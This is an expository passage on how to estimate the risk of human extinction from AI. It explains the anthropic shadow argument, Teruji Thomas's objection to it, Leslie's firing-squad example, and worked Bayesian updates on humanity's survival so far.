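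All of these scores concern extinction from AI by 2100, whether or not AI research succeeds first. To learn about destruction before success, researchers would need to ask forecasters how each event would change their estimate of that outcome. Deaths caused by a fairly weak AI might raise the estimate a great deal, while revenue from deep learning might lower it by suggesting that success will come soon.

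### What survival so far teaches

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom warn against inferring from humanity's past survival that the risk of extinction is low, because nobody would be left to observe a history in which humanity had died out. Their warning applies to the years humanity has survived alongside increasingly capable AI.

Suppose that a certain kind of asteroid impact had a 10% chance of happening over some long period, and that our ancestors had a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such histories, 900 have no impact. The other 100 have one, and observers later exist in only ten of those. So out of 910 histories with observers, ten contain an impact, or about 1.1%. Observers who took their record at face value would put the chance of an impact about nine times too low. In general, if *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving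 it, the share of observers with one in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The deadlier a type of catastrophe is, the more the record understates its likelihood. If nobody ever survives one, *Q* is zero and every observer sees a record without any, however high *P* is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He agrees that we could never find an event in our past that wiped out all life on Earth, but denies that this biases our estimates in the way survivorship bias would. The asteroid example shows why one might agree with him. Imagine that scientists are trying to decide whether the chance of an impact was 10% or 1%:

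| In 1,000 histories | If the chance was 10% | If the chance was 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Observers exist | 910 | 991 |
| Observers exist and see no impact | 900 | 990 |
| Share of observers who see no impact | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The last row shows the shadow: a clean record barely distinguishes the two hypotheses. But observers are also more likely to exist if impacts are rare. If the scientists count their own existence as evidence too, they should compare 900 with 990, as they would have done if they had never heard of the shadow. The dispute is therefore largely about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence.

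The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that humanity's survival can be evidence about a forecast of extinction, despite the objection that nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

The argument for counting survival as evidence about the risk is stronger for AI than for ancient asteroids, because the people making the forecasts were already alive when the danger began. Someone who thought ten years ago that AI had a 5% chance of destroying humanity each year should have given humanity a 60% chance of surviving until today, or a 99% chance if they put the yearly risk at 0.1%. Someone who thought these two estimates were equally likely should, after ten years of survival, lower their probability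 for the 5% estimate from 50% to about 38%.

That calculation assumes a constant risk, which few people who worry about AI believe in. If the danger comes from systems more capable than any that have existed so far, both views imply that humanity would still be here, so its survival is little evidence for either.

Even reaching AGI safely would be weak evidence about the size of a small risk. A forecaster who had given AI a 1% chance of destroying humanity before AGI arrived would have put the chance of survival at 99%, while one who had said 0.01% would have put it at 99.99%. Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should afterwards give the first a 49.8% chance of being right.
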